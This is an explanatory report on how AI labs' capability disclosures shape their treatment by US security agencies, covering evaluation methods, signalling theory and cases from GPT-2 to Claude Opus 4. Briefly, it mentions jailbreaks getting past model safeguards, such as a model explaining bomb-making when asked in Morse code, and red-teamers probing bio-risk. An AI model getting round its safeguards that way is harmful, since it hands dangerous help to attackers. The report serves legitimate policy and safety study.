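# How AI labs' capability disclosures shape their treatment by national security agencies

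## What labs disclose and what national security agencies can do to them

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, tell governments and the public what those models can do. Some of the capabilities they report bear on national security, such as breaking into computers, helping with biological weapons and codebreaking. Agencies weigh these disclosures when they decide whether to buy from a lab or restrict it. In March 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, formally labelled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a risk to its supply chain. In April Axios' *Scoop*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the department that breaks codes and works on cybersecurity, was nonetheless using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, which the company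 had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Reuters, in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), could not immediately verify the account.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tester starts from a threat, such as an intruder taking over a company's network, and turns it into tasks with checkable results, like finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or reading a file that should be out of reach. The tester then gives the model instructions, software tools and a limit on time or computing power, runs it many times, and compares its success rate with a threshold or with human experts' performance. Testers can't let a model complete a biological attack, so in biology they ask it questions about laboratory work or run an "uplift study".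 *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes such a study as a comparison between people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without.

The score depends on both the model and elicitation, the effort the tester puts into drawing out the model's full ability. A model given one plainly worded request may fail because it gets the file format wrong. The same model may pass with better instructions, a tool for running code, twenty attempts and some extra training on similar problems.

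Safeguards, the training, filters and access rules a lab uses to try to stop people from misusing a model, make the score even harder to interpret. A model trained to refuse hacking requests can score close to zero on a hacking test and still have the skill, and a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) may let people use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide the full extent of its capabilities. Testers therefore get more accurate results from a version that does not refuse. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps them tell a refusal from an inability.

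Two accurate figures about the same model can leave opposite impressions. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Measuring only knowledge can overstate the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them, while measuring only resistance can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions on the few it answers. The three measures have different units, so adding them into a single danger score would not make sense. A lab that publishes only one of them may mislead an agency, even if the figure is accurate.

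One success that others can check establishes that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test (a practice network may be easier to enter than a defended one), but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model can break into a certain system once in every hundred tries. A tester who makes fifty tries has about a 60% chance of seeing no success, and may well record that the model cannot do it. An attacker who automates a thousand tries is almost certain to get in, even without better prompts or tools than the tester had. Song and colleagues report that researchers learned only after one system's release that it would explain how to build bombs if a user asked in Morse code. They concluded in 2025 that current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

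A low score is therefore informative only when the effort put into the test is compared with the effort a determined attacker would make. Labs know this but do not always act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one developer's framework, which promised careful prompting, extra training and software tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", and found nothing in it that linked this effort to the effort real attackers might make.

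Outside testers could provide a check, but the lab decides how much access they get. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to each next word. White-box access opens the whole model and lets the tester retrain it. The time allowed also varies. Some outside reviewers get more than twenty working days, and others get no access before release. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more access and time, testers miss fewer dangerous abilities. They also raise fewer false alarms, because they can rerun an experiment and find out that a startling result came from a fault in the test.

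### How a lab sends a capability signal

A capability signal is any disclosure, demonstration or withholding of information that changes what an agency believes a lab's model can do. A lab can send one without intending to, for example by publishing test results only because it promised to.

The most open kind of disclosure is a published safety report, which describes a lab's tests of a new model and the results. Anyone, including rival labs and foreign governments, can read it and compare it with what the model does after release. But the lab chooses the tests, and readers can rarely judge how much effort it put into them.

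Labs also signal something about a model's capabilities by withholding it, meaning that they announce it but either don't release it or give it only to chosen users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Axios reported that around 40 organisations had access, of which Anthropic had named 12. Everyone else has to rely on the lab's description of the model, and the decision to withhold it becomes part of the evidence about how capable it is.

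Private briefings inform decision-makers but give the public little information. In April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss the government's use of Mythos. The public learned from Axios only what the meeting was about and that both sides found it productive.

When a lab gives an agency early access to a model, the agency no longer has to rely on the lab's claims about it. The main American channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and, according to MeriTalk, later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and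 xAI models* (2026) reports that the May agreements allow testing in classified environments. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that developers may also hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions lets the government measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses.

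A live demonstration falls somewhere between a briefing and early access. Officials see that the model can break into a test system, but not how many earlier attempts failed or how the model performs on a target the lab did not choose.

### What agencies can give and what they can impose

The most obvious reward is a contract. Any agency can buy from a lab, and the Department of War buys for the armed forces. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. A negotiation over price and delivery can turn into one about what the military may do with the model, as Anthropic's did when the company refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

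Classified work also requires security clearances, which allow people to handle classified material and companies to keep it on their premises. The Department of War runs the vetting for most government contractors. Without clearances, a lab's staff cannot read classified findings about their own model.

The Secretary of War can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers national security systems. The designation can bar the product from defence work. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government has more typically used the label on companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments. The government designated Anthropic under two laws. According to Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a judge struck down one designation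 in August 2026 and an appeals court upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites the court's opinion to show that the surviving designation rests on a procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The NSA uses AI models, and since June 2026 it has also had a role in regulating them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued that month, has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through a classified testing process. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI.

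Under the order's voluntary framework, a lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government can choose together. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Having a model found dangerous enough to be covered may therefore help a lab reach customers as well as bring it scrutiny.

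The Commerce Department administers export controls. It restricts a particular model by sending the company an export control directive, a letter requiring it to get a licence before foreign nationals may use a named product. The restriction is based on nationality rather than location, so it can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States. CAISI, which is part of the same department, tests models under agreements with the labs but cannot impose penalties itself.

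The president can compel labs to act under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans and purchases to expand production. Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including the authority to gather information. President Biden used that authority in an order requiring labs to report on their training runs and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. The order is no longer in force, but it shows that the act can be used to require disclosures that labs otherwise make voluntarily.

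The reach of Title I is much less clear. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened the company with the act in February, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that priority orders are routine and would move the government to the front of the queue for a model that others can also buy. Since the Korean War, presidents have made little use of the power to allocate a company's services on conditions they choose. The text also doesn't plainly say that the government can demand a product the company does not make. A Claude model retrained without its safeguards would look like such a product, but the same model under looser contract terms might not, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause strengthens the government's case on that point. He adds that the threat may achieve its aim without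 the dispute ever reaching court.

Before using Title I, the president must find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary. A lab that announces its model can do what no other model can gives the government part of the case for that finding. The same announcement fits poorly with a supply chain risk designation, and Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile a government's claim that a company's technology is a risk with a claim that the government must have it. Most of the act's powers need renewal by Congress, and Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that they would expire in December 2026.

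### Truth, effect and purpose

Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely raises three questions: whether it was true, whether it changed how the government treated the company, and whether Anthropic made it for that purpose. The answers may differ, and each question requires a different kind of evidence.

A capability disclosure is true if it matches what the model can do, which test records and independent trials can settle within the limits of elicitation. A lab can be wrong without being dishonest. Here, a lab overstates a capability when it reports more than its own evidence supports, and understates it when it reports less. A lab that tested half-heartedly and then accurately published a low score has misled its readers about the model but has not understated what it found, though it may still deserve blame for the testing.

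Showing that a disclosure changed how an agency treated a lab requires asking what the agency would have done without it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic in March, after a quarrel over contract terms and before the company announced Mythos Preview, so the claims about Mythos cannot have caused the designation. They are a far more plausible reason for the NSA's interest, though Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model. Other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

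Purpose is the hardest of these to establish. A lab that withholds a model out of caution and one that does so to impress a buyer may publish the same announcement and enjoy the same benefit, so the benefit is not evidence of either purpose. Internal messages from the time of the decision might show why the lab withheld the model, as might a record of what it did when caution cost it money.

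## When a lab gains by overstating or hiding a dangerous capability

A lab usually knows more about its model than the agency hearing its claims does. Economists have studied the same problem with job applicants, salesmen and companies, who know more about what they are offering than the buyer does. Their work shows when a lab would gain by misleading an agency and which claims the agency can believe even then, though it can't show what a particular lab intended.

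### Costly signals and withheld models

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75. It raises either worker's wage by 1, so only the more productive workers get it, and the employer identifies both groups correctly. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

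The signal works because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence adds that a worker who invests in education need not think of it as signalling.

Offering outside testers white-box access comes close to Spence's signal. A lab with accurate claims gives up staff time and puts its trade secrets at some risk, while a lab that has exaggerated also risks being found out. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described other costly signals about AI in a 2023 brief. Companies and governments can commit publicly to testing their models, and their reputations suffer if they break the promise. They can spend heavily on testing facilities at the start, or take on verification work whose costs come later. They can also invest in models that are easier to interpret,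 an expense they may recover over time.

Withholding a model from sale costs a lab money too, but whether it works as a costly signal depends on what the agency wants to learn. If the agency wants to know how capable the model is, Spence's condition is reversed, because a strong model would earn more than a weak one and the lab that has it gives up more by withholding it. Suppose the strong model would have earned 5 over the next few months, the weak one would have earned 1, and a reputation for having a dangerous model is worth 3. The lab with the weak model then gains 2 by withholding, and the lab with the strong model loses 2. In this example, an agency should be suspicious of a lab that withholds a model and offers no other evidence.

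Withholding is better evidence that a lab fears what would happen after release. A lab that expects accidents, lawsuits or blame gives up less by waiting than a lab that expects none, so it is more likely to withhold. The lab's fear may still be mistaken. The lab may also lose less by withholding than it seems to, because it can sell access to chosen customers, use the model in its own research and release it later with better safeguards.

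To the extent that all labs would lose similar amounts by waiting, withholding resembles what economists call burned money. Kartik explains in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that this expense, unlike the cost of Spence's signal, does not vary with what the sender privately knows. It can separate senders only if some of them have more to gain from the listener's belief. Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive government might accept the losses from sending a signal and wait, if it expected large enough gains later. A lab that expects a large government contract might likewise accept a few months of lost sales. Patell and Guest add that intentions change as leaders do, so even an honest signal may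 be a poor guide to what the sender will do in a few years.

### Claims that nobody can check

When a lab's chief executive tells officials that the company's next model will be able to disable a power grid, the executive gives up nothing by saying so, and nobody can check the claim yet. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a listener can learn from it when the two sides want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, meaning when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth. The listener learns more when their interests are closer.

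A textbook example shows why exact figures are not credible. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agency wants its response to match the danger exactly, and the lab wants a response 0.1 higher. If the agency took exact figures at face value, the lab would overstate the danger by 0.1. But the lab can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The agency then responds with the average danger in the reported range, which is 0.65 or 0.15. A lab whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so labs below 0.3 prefer to give the lower answer and labs above it prefer the higher one. If the scale were divided into more than two ranges, some labs would gain by misreporting. If the lab wanted a response 0.25 too high, even a two-range report would not be credible.

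Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from an MIT course, describes a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action, whatever the truth, and so can convey nothing. A lab that wants a contract whether or not its model is any good is in this position, so a briefing without evidence should leave the agency's opinion unchanged.

Labs can rarely lie to the government without risk, because they may lose their reputation or face prosecution. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories into those in which claims cannot be verified and those in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Much of what labs tell agencies falls between the two, because an official may discover that a claim was false, but only after the contract is signed.

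### Evidence that an agency can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant selling a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The merchant cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but he can be vague. If he says the box holds at least six, the buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. He therefore does best to disclose the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal findings about his product but not misreport them. The buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as bad news, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

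Labs can make verifiable claims about capabilities by handing over a working exploit, reporting a software flaw that the program's maintainers can confirm, or letting CAISI repeat a test. An agency that reasoned like Grossman's buyers would give a lab no credit for an ability the lab could have demonstrated but didn't.

Full disclosure depends on the buyer knowing that there is something to withhold. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". An agency usually doesn't know which tests a lab ran, so it can't tell a lab that found nothing from one that kept quiet. When Milgrom's buyer has time for only a few findings, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he saw. An agency has reason to be just as cautious about a safety report that presents a handful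 of selected results.

In capability evaluations, a lab that wants to look strong can prove that its model has a dangerous capability, but a lab that wants to look harmless cannot prove that its model lacks one, because a failed test may only reflect weak elicitation. An agency that assumed the worst about everything left unproven would have to treat nearly every model as dangerous. For cases where buyers cannot verify quality directly, Grossman offers a partial substitute for proof, in which the seller gives a warranty against some failure that buyers can observe later. A lab could similarly accept a penalty if someone later showed that its model could do what the lab had said it couldn't.

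### When the incentive changes direction

Grossman's merchant always wants buyers to think the box is fuller, but a lab may want officials to think its model is stronger or weaker, depending on how they would respond. The following example comes from none of these papers, and its numbers are illustrative. For each unit of capability the government believes a model has, the lab gains G because agencies and their contractors want the model. It loses R(1 − s) through restrictions, where s is the government's trust in the lab's safeguards, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The net gain per unit is G − R(1 − s).

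Suppose G is 10 and R is 40. If the government largely trusts the safeguards (s = 0.9), the lab loses 4 per unit to restrictions and comes out 6 ahead, so it gains by overstating what the model can do. If s is 0.5, the lab loses 20 and ends up 10 behind, so it gains by understating. At s = 0.75 the two effects cancel, and an agency has the most reason to take the lab at its word. The model may be identical in all these cases. A widely reported jailbreak or a change of officials could lower s and give a lab that had been advertising its model's hacking ability a reason to play it down.

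The lab always gains, however, by overstating how well its safeguards work. Each rise of 0.1 in s gives the lab 4 more per unit of believed capability, on either side of the point where the sign changes. The gain is therefore larger when the government thinks the model is powerful, so an agency that has just watched an impressive demonstration should be especially careful with the assurances that come with it.

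Penalties for misreporting deter overstatement and understatement unequally. Suppose the penalty is 50 for every unit of misreported capability that an agency discovers. At s = 0.9, a lab gains 6 per unit by overstating, so it expects to lose overall once the chance of discovery exceeds 12%. At s = 0.5, it gains 10 per unit by understating, so the chance must exceed 20%. Understatement is also harder to discover, because someone has to elicit an ability that the lab denies.

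A lab may also want to tell different agencies different things. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show that a speaker can be more truthful with one audience when a second is listening. In private, a lab could describe its model as formidable to an agency that might buy it and as ordinary to export control officials. If it has to make one public statement to both, its incentive to overstate partly offsets its incentive to understate. Private briefings remove this check unless the agencies share what they were told.

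Real gains and losses will rise less evenly than in the example. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is all or nothing, so a small misstatement matters much more to a lab whose model is near the threshold. Officials may also trust a lab's safeguards less as they come to believe its model is more capable, because they want stronger protection around a more dangerous model. The lab would then gain by exaggerating up to a certain level and lose by exaggerating beyond it.

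### Why more advanced labs may stay silent

Competitors also read a lab's warnings and may respond by speeding up their own research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that must weigh this risk against the warning's benefits. The paper opens with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, which could alert defenders to a hazard and rivals to an advance. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is other evidence, however, that labs respond to news of progress. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

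The model has two labs. Lab A has evaluated a system and knows whether the evaluation produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its own research has reached an advanced stage, and how much a report would cost to prepare. It can publish a warning only if it has such evidence, but it can stay silent either way. A warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly reveal A's progress. Outside defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access. Lab B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned research schedule or speeds up.

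B has more to gain from speeding up if A is advanced, because B would then be catching up in a contested market. But speeding up costs money, and it is riskier once the hazard is proven. After a warning, B gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above a threshold, u. Ding assumes that B would keep to its schedule if it had no news.

Lab A receives a reward b for a warning but bears a reporting burden k. The reward includes A's share of the benefit when defenders prevent an accident, plus anything outsiders offer for reporting. If B speeds up, A loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced lab has a lead to lose. When B speeds up after a warning with probability x, an advanced lab reports only if k is below b − K_H x, and a less advanced lab only if k is below b − K_L x. Since k is spread evenly between 0 and C, the share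 of hazards each kind of lab reports is its limit divided by C. With the same evidence and reward, advanced labs stay silent more often because they lose more if B speeds up.

In a numerical example, q, the chance that a lab with evidence of a hazard is advanced, is 0.6, u is 0.4, K_H is 2, K_L is 1, C is 5 and b is 1.4. If B ignored every warning, both kinds of lab would report 28% of their hazards. A warning would then come from an advanced lab 60% of the time, and B would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, no advanced lab would report, so every warning would come from a lab with no lead worth catching. In equilibrium, B speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced labs report 8% of their hazards and other labs report 18%. B then puts the probability that a warning comes from an advanced lab at 0.4, which equals u, the point at which B is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

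Ding proves that the model has only one equilibrium in which labs issue warnings. If q is no greater than u, B never speeds up. If q is greater than u, B speeds up with probability b/b† when b is below b†, and always speeds up once b reaches b†. The threshold b† equals K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u), which is 2.8 with the numbers above.

| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that advanced labs report | 8% | 12% |
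| Hazards that other labs report | 18% | 27% |
| Hazards reported overall | 12% | 18% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B's belief that the warning lab is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the reward rises from 1.4 to 2.1, labs issue more warnings, and many of the new ones come from advanced labs that had been silent. If B still sped up only half the time, the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab would rise to about 51%. B therefore speeds up more often, which discourages enough advanced labs from warning to bring B's estimate of that chance back to 40%. The share of hazards that end in both a warning and a faster rival rises from 6% to 13.5%. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, all true and from the same mix of labs, and could miss the faster race. Ding finds that if some rivals find it harder than others to speed up, their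 estimate rises a little with the reward, but less than it would if they did not respond.

### Rewards, confidential reports and government favour

Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the overall chance of an accident when labs get no outside reward for them. In that case, a lab warns only if the accidents that defenders prevent matter more to it than the burden of reporting, the lost lead and the added danger from B's haste. This result no longer holds when there is an outside reward, because a lab may warn to get the reward even when B's response does more harm than the defenders do good.

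In a separate numerical example from Ding, warnings with no outside reward cut the chance of an accident by about 0.020 percentage points. A modest reward roughly doubles the cut, to 0.039 points, because labs issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld. With a much larger reward, B always speeds up, and the warnings raise the chance of an accident by 0.077 points. If the lab already has a large enough stake in preventing accidents, any outside reward makes matters worse.

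Labs could avoid alerting rivals by reporting to defenders in confidence. If the only channel were confidential, never leaked and reached the same defenders, B would learn nothing from it. In the example with b at 1.4, labs would report 28% of hazards instead of 12%. Ding also considers a confidential channel alongside public warnings that benefits labs slightly less because it reaches fewer defenders. Suppose the benefit is 1.2, compared with 1.4 for a public warning. According to Ding's formulas, less advanced labs still warn publicly, while about half of the advanced labs that report do so in confidence. B speeds up after 10% of public warnings instead of 50%, and labs report about 25% of hazards across both channels. B's belief after a public warning is still 0.4.

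Government favour could act as an outside reward, although Ding's paper includes only publicity, legal protection for companies that comply, and direct subsidies. Suppose agencies prefer to buy from labs that publish warnings, and this preference raises b from 1.4 to 2.1. The agencies would receive 50% more warnings, all of them true, but would see no sign in them that their preference had also sped up the race.

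Punishing labs for what they disclose has the opposite effect. If restrictions lower b to 0.7, labs report 6% of hazards. It also becomes possible that no lab reports anything, because B might assume that any lab that did report was advanced, and speed up. Ding doubts that B would be reasonable to assume this, since a less advanced lab has more to gain by reporting.

Agencies want the strongest models, so they are unlikely to favour all labs equally. Suppose only advanced labs receive an extra 1 for a warning, on top of the original 1.4. Both kinds of lab then report 8% of hazards. B now puts the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab at 0.6, and always responds by speeding up. The bonus reduces the total number of warnings, because B's response also hurts the less advanced labs, which receive no bonus. Agencies could avoid some of these effects by rewarding confidential reports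 as generously as public ones. Ding shows that equal outside rewards cap how often B speeds up after a public warning, however large the rewards become.

Labs in Ding's model cannot issue false warnings, so the model can explain why a lab would hide a dangerous capability but not why it would exaggerate one. The model's warnings also contain no direct information about performance, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results with its April announcement, and rivals could infer its progress from them. In the model, advanced labs are quieter only while a rival can still catch up. If the rival could not, news of the lead would discourage it, and the advanced lab would have reason to disclose its progress.

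The receiver in Ding's model is also a rival deciding how fast to work, whereas a national security agency can ask for test records, run its own evaluation, or compare a lab's public warnings with its private briefings. A lab that expected such checks would have less to gain from silence than the lab in Ding's model does.

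## Withheld models, biological risk findings and chip exports, 2019 to early 2026

### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, but released only a version 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company called withholding it an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model. It also urged governments to measure more systematically how quickly such systems were improving.

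Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time, which is why so many articles about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. Companies announce ordinary products this way, so the briefing shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it withheld the model to get it.

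Howard thought the first complaint missed the point. GPT-2 involved no great advance in method, but it amazed every layperson he had spoken to. He argued that showing something can be done is often the hardest step. He did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in 2019 was weak evidence of how capable it was, because the company had no commercial product and lost no sales by waiting. The samples and description of its method that OpenAI had published gave outsiders better evidence. Howard estimated that copying the model in a month would take 80 rented processors and about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By the end of August, a group at Brown University had published a similar model.

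OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave outside researchers access and monitored online forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people on these forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that they showed little technical understanding and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The paper attributed the discussion to media attention after the launch, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the people it was worried about. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its monitoring could reveal little about skilled criminals or state-backed groups, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with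 GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have been sound despite the lack of visible misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, retrained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version's at 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI had stated its fears as possibilities and admitted its doubts, so it is hard to accuse it of overstatement, though many headlines went further. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's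 policy director, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

### Early tests of biological risk

By 2023 labs were warning about biological weapons, and outsiders could check much less of what they said. That July Dario Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee about six months of work with biosecurity experts. He said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models without adequate safeguards could fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

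He gave no test scores but offered senators private briefings, and said that officials already briefed had found the results "disquieting". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) recorded the same reaction from both parties at the hearing. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, which might have helped an attacker, but the public could not judge how strong the evidence was.

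Along with the warning, Amodei asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, including advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to require safety tests before companies release new models. The tests would have constrained Anthropic too, and he accepted that they might slow AI development substantially. Restrictions on selling chips abroad would have constrained the company much less, because it buys chips rather than selling them.

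The first public experiments gave less cause for alarm. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published in January 2024 by RAND, an American research institute, tested two unnamed models as they stood in summer 2023. The researchers recruited 12 teams of three people to play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of the models. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a low score for either sharply reduced a plan's overall result.

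The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans could have served as the basis for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, but they had not measured how far beyond.

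With so few teams, the study could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data were compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, so the study partly measured the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. The researchers later added a team skilled in jailbreaks, which got the highest score, 5.24. After reading the team's chat records, they attributed the score to its diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The team's plan had also skipped a review stage that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

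OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger experiment on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose which of them also got GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, each covering one stage in creating a biological threat. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

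Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who run many tests will find some apparent effects by chance, so they require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, for example, the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.25% per test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

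The correction guards against false alarms, but a safety test has more reason to guard against missing a danger, as OpenAI pointed out. Its summary said GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", a stronger claim than such a small study can support. But the company published the figures that its critics used against it, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding the result. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, advised against treating either study as conclusive. He pointed out that OpenAI's grading gave no credit for later steps if a participant missed an early one, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. He also warned that people will suspect a conflict of interest if labs pay for their own studies, while independent researchers may not get the unreleased or modified models they need.

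### Stricter safeguards in 2025

The 2024 results describe models that much stronger ones have since replaced. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, so it added filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and strengthened its defences against theft of the model.

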